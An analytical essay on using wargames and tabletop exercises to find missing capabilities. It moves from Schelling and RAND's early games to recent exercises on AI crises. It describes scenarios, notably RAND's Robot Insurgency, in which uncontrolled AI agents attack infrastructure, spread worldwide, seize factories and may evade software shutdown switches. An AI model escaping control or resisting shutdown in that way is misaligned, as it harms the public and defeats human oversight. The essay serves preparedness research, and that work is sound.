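The economist Thomas Schelling made the best-known argument for using games to discover things. In a 1987 essay, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020), he conceded that many of the advantages of games are not unique to them. Games motivate people, help them memorise a map and let them mock their own side's policies while playing a role, but these benefits don't explain why careful analysis couldn't produce the same insights. His explanation was what he called an impossibility theorem: nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him".

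This argument is hard to fault as logic, but it shows only that a planner needs somebody else, and a colleague's review of the plan might be enough. Schelling had given a better reason for games in 1964, when he, Robert Levine and William Jones argued about crisis games in a series of drafts that they circulated through RAND's internal mail. According to A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a blog post, Levine thought the exchange still relevant enough to republish in 1991.

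In a companion post, A Horse of Peas (2007) quotes Schelling's definition of a game, which requires at least two separate centres of decision, neither of which knows the other's plans. Because of that separation, players bluff, dare each other and misread each other's intentions, which a team working together can't do, however clever its members are. Schelling also compared the designer of a game to someone who has hidden a face in a drawing. The artist can no longer look at the picture without seeing the face, so he has to show it to somebody else to learn how hard it is to find.

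By that definition, most tabletop exercises aren't games. Everyone sits at one table, hears the same briefing and works on the same problem. Organisations can misunderstand each other without being enemies, so separating them may be useful even for a hazard like ammonia, where emergency planners may feel they don't need an opponent. In Crimson Contagion, participants still understood "lead" in two different ways after two rounds of discussion, perhaps because everyone had heard the same sentence and agreed to it. If planners had put HHS and FEMA in separate rooms and asked each to write its first ten orders, the difference might have shown up in an afternoon.

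### What players have found

The hotline between Washington and Moscow is the clearest candidate for a missing capability that a game revealed. RAND's *A focus on gaming for research* traces the idea to a RAND game in 1961, when neither government's leader had a quick, direct way to send the other a message. RAND has an obvious reason to credit its own game, and other people may have had the same idea. The two governments set up the line in 1963, after messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The game may have supplied the idea, but a real emergency was probably the main reason the governments acted on it, as with smallpox vaccine.

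Bartels (2017), in *Adding Shots on Target*, gives two more recent examples from RAND, where she designs games. One team had built a mathematical model of how a conflict in space might escalate and ran a short game to check whether experts behaved as the model predicted. They mostly did, but they also took some actions purely to signal their intentions, and the designers had left such actions out of the model. In a separate series of games about a Russian attack on the Baltic states, players repeatedly realised that the capitals lie so close to the border that defending forces would have to be there already. Anyone could have measured the distance on a map, but the players evidently hadn't drawn that conclusion until they had to move troops across it.

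Bartels describes such "a-ha" moments as a gap between what somebody expected and what happened in the game. Either the players or the designers had an incomplete picture of the problem. This description is useful because it lets an observer record a discovery. It also makes discovery depend on what people believed beforehand, which few after-action reports mention.

The most famous success took much longer. American naval officers played out a war with Japan at the Naval War College in the years before the Second World War, and Admiral Chester Nimitz later remarked that nothing in the real war had surprised him except kamikaze tactics, according to the Hoover Institution. He was speaking in hindsight and may have remembered his old college generously. Even if he was right, the exception is a large one. The officers played many times against a thinking opponent, and apparently nobody playing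 Japan thought of deliberately crashing aircraft into ships. Bartels, in an article on games in military education, attributes the college's innovations to decades of replaying with different scenarios, roles and rules, while a permanent staff compared the results. A city that holds one tabletop exercise a year gets far less repetition.

### Exploring, inventing and evaluating

Bartels has also sorted the games that inform policy into four types, which Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. System exploration games draw out experts' views on how a problem works and may develop. Games of alternative conditions vary the circumstances to show how decisions change. Innovation games are used to find options that break with current practice, and evaluation games are used to judge players' actions against a standard.

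Central City could run any of the four types on the same leak. It could ask a chemist, a dispatcher and a bus driver to play out how the afternoon would unfold, compare a leak at 5:40 p.m. with one at 3 a.m., let players protect the school however they choose, or time the alert. HSEEP's forms fit the last type far better than the others, because an evaluation guide needs a standard and the other three types can do without one. Players are most likely to discover a capability that nobody has described while they are exploring the problem or inventing ways around it, without a list of correct actions to complete.

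Bartels's advice on timing partly supports FEMA. In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016), she writes that games are especially powerful early, when the nature of the problem is still unclear, and less helpful once leaders are fairly sure of their approach. HSEEP also puts discussion early, but mainly to get a plan ready for testing. By the time Central City reaches its game, everyone has grown attached to the annex. By Bartels's reasoning, the city should play its most open game before the workshop, while the plan's purpose can still change.

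It should probably also keep that game separate from any test. War on the Rocks published six rules drawn from a failed American military exercise. The first is never to mix a seminar game, an experiment and a real-world exercise, because nobody can then analyse any of them properly.

### What the scenario leaves out

According to *A Horse of Peas*, Levine, who had played in RAND's games himself, worried that players come to see the one future they have acted out as more likely than all the futures they haven't. He also objected that designers invent a history to start the crisis ("ersatz history") and cast people who don't resemble the leaders they represent ("ersatz people"). He thought these distortions damaged games even as a source of hypotheses, the modest use that most defenders fall back on.

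Jones replied that designers could get plausible scenarios for three or four years ahead by starting from that day's newspapers and adding only future equipment. He claimed only that this was better than alternatives such as refighting the last war. Jones had helped run the games he was defending, but he correctly expected the Arab-Israeli conflict and the quarrel between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus to last. The method suits long-running disputes but is much less helpful for a hazard that hasn't yet been in the newspapers.

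Perla and McGrady (2011), who are enthusiasts for gaming, describe a version of the problem that is harder to fix in *Why Wargaming Works*. In what they call the sanitary fantasy, designers assume that nothing embarrassing will happen and nobody will misbehave. Their example is the abuse of prisoners by American soldiers at Abu Ghraib. A game about the strategy of the Iraq war would have covered alliances, insurgents and electricity supplies, but it would have missed the abuse, which changed how the Arab world saw the United States. Adding an opposing team helps, but even expert opponents are "slaves to their own worldviews". This limits Schelling's argument that a second player can think of things that would never occur to the first, because two players who went to the same staff college may differ little in what occurs to them.

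RAND's earliest political and military games show how much depends on who is playing. In the early 1950s, its mathematicians and its social scientists each created simulations of nuclear crises. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons and the social scientists held back, according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021). A president who holds back has needs that one who launches does not, such as a way to negotiate while forces stay on alert. Anyone who had watched only the mathematicians would have had little reason to list those needs.

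*The myth of preparedness*, an article in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, goes further and argues that preparedness works like a ritual, suppressing the possible consequences of unexpected events. That is too sweeping, since the health officials learned from their exercise that they had tents but no staff. But it fairly describes an exercise in which planners script every surprise in advance.

### Powers that players don't have

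People in a discussion can also solve a problem with means that don't exist. Watkins's tabletop players could use fire trucks that didn't exist, and a player in a national game can close an airport or take over a company just by saying so. Bartels's remedy is to give each team realistic resources, authorities and permissions. This works well for testing a plan but limits discovery, because players who may use only what exists will never try to use something that doesn't.

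When players invent a power, they are often roughly describing a missing capability. If a player in Central City says "we'll just track the cloud from the air", the idea is lost whether the facilitator rules it out or lets it succeed. A better facilitator would write it down, ask who could do it, and make the team carry on without it. The list of moves that players wanted to make but couldn't might be more useful than the list of tasks they completed.

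Even when a move is allowed, someone has to decide what happens next. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies competing to develop advanced AI. Players can propose almost any policy, and the facilitator has to judge on the spot how it turns out, including whether a government succeeds in nationalising a company and how safe an advanced AI system is. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators didn't all decide these outcomes in the same way. If a team succeeds because the facilitator thinks its idea sounds reasonable, the team has learned only the facilitator's opinion.

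In the field, participants can discover that such opinions are wrong when they use the equipment and cover the distances, as they did with the expired password in Central City's drill. Bartels's rule of thumb for sponsors is that a wargame is not the best way to get a number. A discussion can establish that the city needs to know where the cloud is, but not whether a drone can fly through ammonia vapour or how many minutes the flight takes.

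People can discuss things that nobody knows how to simulate. An article on CIMSEC, a website on naval affairs, counts talking about something as a legitimate way to include it in a game, and gives cyber warfare as an example because it was complex, new and poorly understood. Discussion lets participants consider such a subject, but it doesn't supply the missing facts.

### When the room agrees

Perla and McGrady argue that games work because players, unlike readers of a novel, have to act on the plot, and so come away with something close to a real memory, a "synthetic experience". Part of their evidence is an experiment in which students who had read a suspenseful account of George Washington's election took longer to confirm that he was the first president. They admit that this doesn't prove much. If they are right, though, their explanation should also make people nervous about games,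 because it shows why players take a finding to heart but is little help in judging whether the finding is true.

A novel or wargame can affect people strongly even if it gets the biology wrong. In an example from Perla and McGrady, President Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a thriller about biological terrorism, in 1998, and it reportedly affected him more than everything he had heard from official sources. The White House ran a wargame on the subject at about the same time, and he went on to ask Congress for another $294 million for counter-terrorism. Perla and McGrady criticise the wargame Dark Winter for assuming that each smallpox patient would infect ten others, a rate they consider far too high.

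Levine warned in 1964 that if a game's result looks like a confirmed policy conclusion, people will probably read it as one. Rubel says games can produce "valid-looking garbage". Even specialists find it hard to distinguish acceptance from truth. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017), a working group's report, gives a four-part working definition of validity, and one part is that the sponsor accepts the game as valid. The group called its definitions necessary but insufficient.

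The sociologist Lee Clarke studied what happens when an organisation writes such agreement into a plan. In a piece for his publisher, the University of Chicago Press, he recalls visiting the public library in Valdez, the Alaskan town where the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline ends, and finding that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. He later told a former oil worker that the plans he had been reading were like "fantasy documents", and the phrase became the central idea of his 1999 book. *Mission Improbable* applies it to plans for rebuilding society after a nuclear war, carrying out mass evacuations after a meltdown and cleaning up very large oil spills. Organisations presented all of these plans as promises they could keep.

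Alyeska, the company that ran the pipeline for seven oil companies, had a contingency plan for spills. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, a state official told Alyeska's president to get aircraft ready at once to spray dispersant. After ten days of fieldwork that summer, Clarke reported that the call was especially urgent because some of the aircraft and chemicals were in places such as Arizona.

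A tabletop exercise on that plan could easily seem to go well. A facilitator describes the spill, somebody says "we send the aircraft", and the group moves on to the press conference. A participant might almost as easily ask where the aircraft are, which could end the fantasy that the meeting would otherwise strengthen. Guillén (2001), reviewing Clarke's book, describes this kind of planning as a way to reassure various groups that an organisation can deal with an emergency. Clarke's argument implies that the question often goes unasked because people who need the plan to reassure somebody have little motive to invite anyone who would ask it.

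Defenders of gaming mostly answer these criticisms by claiming less. Bartels wants sponsors to use wargames to learn instead of to prove things. In her account, a game produces a hypothesis, which other methods then have to test. The Hoover Institution similarly argues that games don't predict the outcome of a crisis but can help explain the choices that lead to one, especially if analysts look for patterns across many games. This is a good reply to Rubel's complaint and to half of Levine's. It doesn't help with the needs that a scenario prevents from coming up, because other methods can't test a hypothesis that nobody has formed.

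### Does it help to play again?

How many runs of a game it takes to reveal a gap depends on how obscure the gap is. As an illustration, with numbers that don't come from real exercises, suppose that each run has a 0.3 probability of revealing a particular gap and that the runs are independent. The probability that at least one of four runs reveals it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent, and nine runs raise that to 96 percent. If a more obscure gap has a probability of only 0.05 per run, four runs have a 19 percent chance of revealing it, and it takes 59 runs to pass 95 percent.

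If a scenario leaves no room for the gap to appear, repeating it will never reveal the gap. Planners usually can't tell whether a scenario has this problem. Suppose that half of the scenarios they might write exclude the gap, and that each run of one of the others has a 0.6 chance of revealing it. A single run of a randomly chosen scenario then has a 0.3 chance of revealing the gap, but the chance that four runs will reveal it depends on how many different scenarios the planners use.

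| How planners use four runs | Chance that at least one reveals the gap |
|---|---|
| Four scenarios, one run each | 76% |
| Two scenarios, two runs each | 66% |
| One scenario, four runs | 49% |

With one scenario the chance never rises above 50 percent, however often people play it. An organisation with a fixed budget would do better to write new scenarios than to refine an existing one and run it in many places.

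Sessions that share people are also not independent. The study of 43 Intelligence Rising sessions draws on three facilitators who had helped to design the game and regularly compared notes. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the sessions. Many players came from circles already interested in AI risk. In at least 39 sessions, some of the players were working in AI development or governance or training to do so, which made the play more realistic but also more alike. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limits. A theme that came up in most of the games may be important, or it may be what the three facilitators and their acquaintances tend to think about.

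Researchers who want firmer results have tried to make games more like experiments. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (2021) recommends repetition and control, and presents the International Crisis Wargame, developed in 2018, as a demonstration. A researcher who wants to know whether different players make the same choice should give them all the same scenario. But this control makes it harder to find needs that nobody has thought of, so a researcher looking for those should keep changing the scenario.

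Either approach takes many runs, and Perla and McGrady point out that games with many people in a room are difficult to repeat and can't be replicated the way a computer simulation can. AI players might make repetition easier. *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025) describes a wargame that paired six human players with AI agents, each with its own temperament. But agents that run on the same underlying model may well overlook the same things even if their temperaments differ, so a thousand such games could be closer to the bottom row of the table than the top.

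### Testing a claimed discovery

If an after-action report lists a missing capability as a discovery, a sceptical reader can first check whether the gap was already in the briefing, as Dark Winter's vaccine shortage was. Such a gap may be real, and acting it out may persuade people who had ignored it on paper, but the players didn't discover it. The best safeguard is for the designers to write down every gap they expect and seal the list before play starts. Bartels advises recording what both players and designers believed beforehand. As Schelling's hidden face illustrates, this has to happen before play because people who have seen the answer can't say how obvious it was.

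The next thing to look for is recurrence across different groups and scenarios. Suppose players in the model also have a 0.1 chance per run of persuading themselves of a particular gap that isn't real. Over four independent runs, that false gap comes up at least once 34 percent of the time, but twice or more only 5 percent of the time. Requiring two appearances therefore removes most of the false alarms, but it also lowers the chance of catching the real gap from 76 percent to 35 percent. A gap that has come up once should stay on the list as a lead, but no money should be spent on it until it comes up again or somebody confirms it by other means. The Baltic finding does well by this standard, since RAND's players kept reaching it in games with different participants and conditions.

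Then somebody should try to write the gap down as a task with an owner. "Better situational awareness" is too vague. "Within 10 minutes of first notice, (owner) will map the ammonia cloud street by street" is specific enough to argue about, and it follows FEMA's pattern for a target. Since nobody can do the task yet, the owner is whoever would have to build the capability. If the players can't agree on an owner, they should record that too, because the task will probably still lack one at the next exercise. Writing the task in full also guards against Alyeska's problem, because players are less likely to approve a task without scrutiny when it states where the aircraft are kept.

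The last test is to check the claim outside the room. When twenty people at a table say "nobody can do this", they are making a claim about the whole world based on what they happen to know. Federal agencies already run computer models that forecast where a chemical cloud will drift, so a phone call might show that Central City only lacked a contact. If the forecasts are too coarse to tell one street from the next, the claim still holds and can be stated more precisely. For claims that a call can't settle, Bartels suggests studying how an organisation has behaved in the past, consulting a wider group of experts or trying the idea in an exercise with real forces. More detailed studies of particular capabilities did follow the Baltic games. For Central City the obvious next step is a drill in which a dispatcher requests a forecast and somebody times how long it takes to arrive.

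## What have exercises on AI loss of control found?

Gruetzemacher (2026) points out that researchers have done extensive work on preventing the loss of control of an AI system, but very little on what to do once it has happened. A government facing such an event would have fewer people to call than officials in Central City, who can call someone to forecast where a gas cloud will drift.

Since 2024, several organisations have held discussion-based exercises on AI crises and published what their players asked for. Most of these exercises were about people misusing or attacking AI systems. Two clearly involved an AI system that had escaped control, or might have: Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times, and a single simulation by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Players in those five sessions made many requests, most of which repeated the briefing or had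 come up in exercises thirty years earlier, but a few look like new findings.

### From nuclear weapons to rogue AI agents

RAND's AI exercises follow the Day After method, which RAND researchers used in the early 1990s to study the spread of nuclear weapons. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, describe four series of exercises for the US Air Force, each with its own crisis. In one, Moscow had lost central control of the Soviet arsenal, and in another, two newly nuclear-armed states in South Asia went to war.

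Groups of 6 to 12 people acted as advisers to the president and worked through three steps. They began with the "Day Of" a critical change, such as a hostile country brandishing its first nuclear weapons, and wrote the president a memo recommending what to do. The organisers then moved the scenario to the "Day After" somebody had used a nuclear weapon, and the group wrote a second memo. Finally, the players went back months or years to the "Day Before" and considered which policies might have prevented the crisis or reduced its effects. The last step is the most promising for finding missing capabilities, because by then the players know what they lacked and can ask for things that take years to build.

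The researchers had considered four other methods. A literature review would have covered only people who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. They thought questionnaire answers would depend too much on the wording and would look more precise than they were. They also rejected two-sided games, with one team playing the new nuclear power, because each game might develop differently and the results would be hard to compare. Rejecting two-sided games made the exercises easier to analyse, but it removed the separate, thinking opponent that Schelling considered essential to a game. In HSEEP's terms, the Day After is a tabletop exercise, in which the organisers decide beforehand what the adversary does.

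In total, 239 people took part in at least one of the nuclear exercises. The organisers chose them deliberately, and 39 worked at RAND. Millot and colleagues said their findings had no statistical weight and claimed only to have identified the main schools of thought in Washington, which is much easier than identifying a capability that nobody has described.

In 1995, RAND used the method for cyberattacks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reports on six runs about a future conflict between Iran and the United States, in which attacks on computer networks could reach American territory. The exercises showed that the United States had no adequate way to tell such an attack from an accident or to identify who was behind it. Most players thought that shutting down a whole infrastructure would be no defence, and some doubted that anyone could do it during a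 crisis. The organisers introduced the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a protected core of systems and procedures that would keep the country running. The players liked it, and a study of its feasibility became one of the recommendations. A reader who saw only the recommendation could easily have thought the idea came from the players.

### Four runs of Robot Insurgency

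*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs that RAND held over two months from the spring of 2025. Each took two hours and required no preparation from the players. They acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who recommend a course of action to the president, and a facilitator chaired the meeting as National Security Advisor. RAND had reduced the three steps to two turns and kept the "Day Before" as an optional extra called backcasting, in which players reason back from the crisis to what could have prevented it.

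The first turn opens after a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that run water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, an expert tells the committee that the attackers were AI agents, programs that act without a person directing each step. Nobody controls them or knows their goals, and they do not communicate. They have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories.

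In the first turn, every group tried to work out who had attacked, because their response depended on it. If it was China, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks. A government would find it very hard to mobilise against a country while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess could rule out the right response. Players therefore also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating possibly compromised data centres and strengthening defences for military communications.

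All four groups wanted to switch off the machines most at risk, but they did not know which machines those were or whether the government could switch them off. Lacking a better guide, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the AI agents but was unsure how. Suggestions ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics across an area regardless of who is using them.

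Two of the groups also discussed whether civilians should help by destroying robots and other connected machines that could become dangerous. Some players thought this might be necessary, but others replied that civilians could wreck systems that the response depended on. Neither group reached agreement.

Smith and colleagues draw three priorities from the four runs. Players wanted a way to analyse AI models and cyberattacks quickly, critical infrastructure that could survive an attack of this kind, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the second turn.

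### What was already in the briefing?

The first check on a claimed discovery is whether the organisers gave it to the players. In RAND's synopsis of the first turn, the US government struggles to attribute the attack and considers whether to shut down digital systems. The players also discussed courses of action that fictional staffs had drafted for them. When they asked for better attribution and a way to shut systems down, they were largely repeating the problem that RAND had given them. Any group responding to an unknown attacker would be expected to want to know who it was.

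Many of the other findings were not new. The players of 1995 had already worried about identifying an attacker, and they favored a protected core of systems, which resembles the backups for finance, food and health care that all four groups wanted in 2025. All four also asked for a back channel to China, which would serve roughly the same purpose for rogue AI agents as the hotline between Washington and Moscow did for nuclear crises. Agreement across thirty years is a fair reason to think that these needs are real, and it suggests that the United States does not need another exercise to learn about them.

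The incompatible responses are more likely to be a discovery. RAND told the players that the attacker was unknown but, as far as the published synopsis shows, did not tell them that China might be the enemy under one explanation and an indispensable partner under another. This makes the general wish for attribution more specific, because the government would need to know quickly whether an AI agent was acting alone, even if it could not yet tell whose agent it was.

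Another candidate came out of the discussion of shutdowns. Some players realised that a software switch might not work on a machine an AI agent had already taken over, and suggested building physical switches into such machines. They had combined two facts that everybody in the room knew, much as the caretaker and the fire chief did with the school's ventilation.

The most interesting item on RAND's list came up in only one run. All four groups recommended a response that would need large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. One group pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised much of the telecommunications network, so nobody could trust the phones or email needed for that coordination. As far as the report shows, the other three groups missed this. If each group had a one-in-four chance of noticing the problem, all four would have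 missed it about 32 percent of the time. That estimate is rough and based on very little data, but it shows how easily RAND could have finished the series without anyone raising the problem. In the opening summary, Smith and colleagues attribute the wish for secure communications and backup systems to "many participants", and only the detailed list shows that the communications problem came up in a single run.

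### How a question becomes a missing capability

In a Robot Insurgency run, a notetaker records the issues, capabilities and playbooks (prepared plans for a type of crisis) that players ask for or that their discussion implies. RAND analysts who watched the session then pick out the key issues from the notes, meaning the judgements on which the players' decisions depended. From each issue they infer what information, capability or playbook would have helped. For example, players asked which machines they could shut down without shutting down all of them. The analysts inferred that the government would need to know which machines were in use, be able to work with the companies that owned them, and possibly have shutdown switches and manual backups.

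RAND used the same procedure in *Viral Uplift*, a series of ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-designed virus that escapes by accident. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. RAND used the key issues to draw up a list of capabilities, including a way to monitor who was acquiring the technology, and then proposed playbooks for using those capabilities to address the issues.

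This is a sensible way to use two hours of talk, and it can catch needs that no player states outright. HSEEP has nothing like it, since an exercise guide starts from tasks already written down. But analysts following this procedure can record almost any uncertainty as a missing capability. If a player asks whether the government can disconnect a data centre and nobody in the room knows, the analysts may list that capability as missing, although a lawyer or a network engineer elsewhere might have answered the question in a minute. Smith and colleagues do not describe checking the list against what agencies and companies can already do.

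The lists also mix things people could settle by talking with things somebody would have to invent or build. RAND has separate headings for capabilities and playbooks, but it puts the back channel to China under capabilities and diplomatic channels under playbooks. The table re-sorts the main requests, and its last two columns are a judgement based on RAND's descriptions.

| What players asked for | Runs | Was it new? | What is missing? |
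|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid attribution and analysis of AI models | All four | Attribution was in the briefing; the conflict between responses was probably new | Partly a capability, partly an arrangement with the AI companies that have the experts |
| Targeted shutdown of machines and infrastructure | All four | Shutdown was in the briefing; physical switches were an addition | An inventory, agreements with owners, and then equipment |
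| A way to attack the AI agents | All four | A general wish | A capability that nobody has specified |
| Backups for finance, food and health care | All four | No, the 1995 exercises had a similar idea | A capability that people can describe but have not paid for |
| A back channel to China | All four | Familiar from the Cold War | An agreement |
| Communications that the agents cannot compromise | One | Probably | A capability, though governments have parts of it |
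| Public messaging | Two | A general wish, apart from the dispute over civilians | A plan, and a decision about what to ask of people |
| An understanding of the agents' motives | Not stated | RAND had left the motives out of the scenario | Knowledge that may not exist |

A way to attack the agents is the clearest missing capability in the table, but the request for it is also the vaguest. In FEMA's wording it would begin "Within (time), (owner) will", and nobody in four runs could supply a verb more precise than "attack". Players suggested everything from isolating a building to an electromagnetic pulse, so they agreed on the result they wanted but didn't know how to achieve it. The communications problem is much easier to write down, and a planner could start work on it immediately: "Within two hours of losing the public networks, (owner) will connect the White House with (number) cloud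 companies by a route that does not use them."

All four groups wanted the first capability, and only one thought of the second. Recurrence is good evidence that a need is real, but the scenario made this need so obvious that any group would have mentioned it. Ranking the requests by frequency would put the least usable one near the top.

The players' call for a response plan, one of the three headline priorities, is harder to assess because RAND had set out to learn which playbooks they thought somebody should write, so they were always likely to ask for some. But they specifically wanted a plan and the means to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, and said that the United States had neither done the thinking nor built the capabilities for this. A workshop could produce the plan. However, a plan that told an agency to "track compromised systems" when it had no way to do so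 would be close to the fantasy documents that Clarke found in Alaska.

### Fifty players and one team of authors

Fifty people played Robot Insurgency, with 11 to 14 in each run. Two hours split evenly among the players in a run would give each about nine to eleven minutes to speak, less any time spent on briefings.

| Run | Current or former officials | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
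|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Two-thirds of the players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Junior analysts made up three-quarters of the third run, and only the fourth resembled an actual meeting of officials. The officials included former deputy secretaries who had made such decisions. But RAND chose the officials largely for their connection to AI policy or interest in it, and its AI experts suggested some of the names. A real committee would have more people who had never thought about the subject.

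RAND says it invited people from government, universities and think tanks, but mentions no AI companies, cloud providers or robot manufacturers. This was a significant gap, because the players kept concluding that such companies would have to do most of the work. For instance, they asked how a shutdown would work on imported robots, and no robot manufacturer was there to answer. A company engineer might have told them that the capability existed, or that it was impossible.

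The runs were not independent either. Between them, RAND used what it had learned from earlier groups to adjust the scenario and the courses of action and sharpen the discussion. That is a good way to improve an exercise, but if the options given to later groups included an idea from the first run, its appearance in all four runs would be weaker evidence that the groups agreed independently. Smith and colleagues say only that the changes were small.

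RAND also chose the hazard, wrote the scenario, led the discussion, took the notes, and decided which parts of it mattered. Two colleagues reviewed the report, which says its list covers only what came up in these exercises, and nothing suggests that RAND distorted what it heard. But RAND had deliberately tilted the scenario towards loss of control, and people who have built a crisis around AI agents in water systems will probably be quick to notice when a player worries about water systems. Sealing a list of expected needs before play would reduce part of this risk of bias with little effort.

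The wider series provides some independent support. Girven writes on RAND's blog about the geopolitics of AI that the team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times within a year. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers one of these, in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at any intellectual task, while an American company claims to have it already. The scenario includes no attack on robots, but according to Girven, players in its six runs also wanted rapid analysis of AI threats. The request therefore does not depend on the details of Robot Insurgency. It might still depend on the format, which was the same, or on the authors, since Predd and Smith worked on both reports.

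RAND's plan for further runs would be more informative than repeating the old ones. RAND may give future players a capability that earlier players asked for, such as rapid attribution, and see whether it helps. If players learned within minutes that an AI agent was responsible but still had no idea what to do about it, money would be better spent on containment than on rapid attribution. RAND may also give players ready-made playbooks to criticise, which is much closer to what HSEEP expects of a tabletop exercise.

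In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that running more hand-picked scenarios would still leave gaps. They point out that 12 of 15 national planning scenarios in the United States concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that the government derived from them. They instead choose three either-or features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and collect a scenario for each of the eight combinations. Four runs of Robot Insurgency cover only one of those combinations. In a small trial of their method, the researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities themselves. For some loss-of-control scenarios, they judged that 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a government lacking any one of them would fail. If that is even roughly right, a capability that an exercise overlooks could matter as much as all those it identifies.

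### A simulation with a foreign power in the room

The second exercise on loss of control took place on April 8, 2025, alongside a conference at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies in Washington. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. The organisers then added signs of foreign interference, infrastructure weaknesses, and the possibility that China had achieved artificial general intelligence. Some players played American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and others played foreign actors, including China.

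This design was more promising than RAND's because teams with different interests can surprise each other, and because the players did not know whether control had been lost. RAND's players learned the truth after a simulated week, whereas a real government might spend that week arguing over whether a laboratory's strange logs meant anything. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that teams struggled to verify intelligence, choose a proportionate response and contain the system, but it does not describe what any team tried or say how many people took part.

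Peter Huang, a participant, said, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual", and added that it seemed impossible to write a plan that would cover all the possible threats. He may be mistaken about the second point, because planners could borrow much of such a plan, including who convenes whom, from plans for other emergencies. They could not borrow the part that covers what people would do to the AI system itself.

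The players had begun the workshop by reviewing the institute's latest research on AI risks, so their concerns were bound to overlap with the organisers'. The institute said the results would inform its next phase of work on loss of control. In February 2026 it published *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report on indications and warning. Its first author had co-hosted the simulation. That topic fits an exercise in which players could not tell whether anything had happened, although the institute may have chosen it for other reasons.

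### Three cabinets and a chatbot

The best-placed players took part in exercises on a hazard other than loss of control. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe organised them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in a two-turn Day After exercise.

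Criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the players' own government, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the first turn, the government can put pressure on the developer. In the second, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards. The new model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run a copy, so no single company can restrict its use. This is not loss of control, because people still control every copy, but the players likewise cannot solve the problem by asking the operator to switch the system off.

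The officials had no agreed threshold for when a series of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding to it. This finding is stronger than most because it concerns what the officials did, which a notetaker could observe directly without having to infer a need from a question. The remedy is a plan, and a fairly easy one to make, since ministers can agree on a threshold in a meeting. A new capability would not remove the officials' other difficulty, which was that they found it awkward to act against a company their government had funded, because that meant admitting a failure and accepting the political damage.

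Officials also wanted the technical capacity to evaluate AI models without relying on the developer's word. This is not surprising, because the scenario required them to manage without it. These governments may well lack the capability, but somebody has already described it and others are building it, since the UK AI Security Institute exists to do this kind of work. England was in a similar position at Exercise Alice, when it lacked a way to quarantine thousands of people and South Korea had one. An institute that tests AI models is also not a neutral judge of whether governments need one.

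Before the exercises, two of the four authors, van Soest and Zakaria, had helped write *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report on how to prepare for loss of control. Officials in three countries may have reached similar views on their own, but the organisers knew the subject well enough to anticipate many of those views.

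Canada's government has also discussed AI scenarios. *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on a full-day exercise that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held with the Privy Council Office in spring 2025. The participants came from government, universities and business. The authors call their findings preliminary and recommend that governments immediately assess the most challenging scenarios, which is in effect a request for more planning.

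### From a tabletop exercise to a playbook

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, held the exercise that came closest to following HSEEP's progression. On June 13, 2024, it gathered more than 50 AI experts at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, for a four-hour tabletop exercise. Amazon Web Services, Palantir and foreign governments also sent people, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The exercise therefore included people who run AI systems, whose absence RAND's players had felt.

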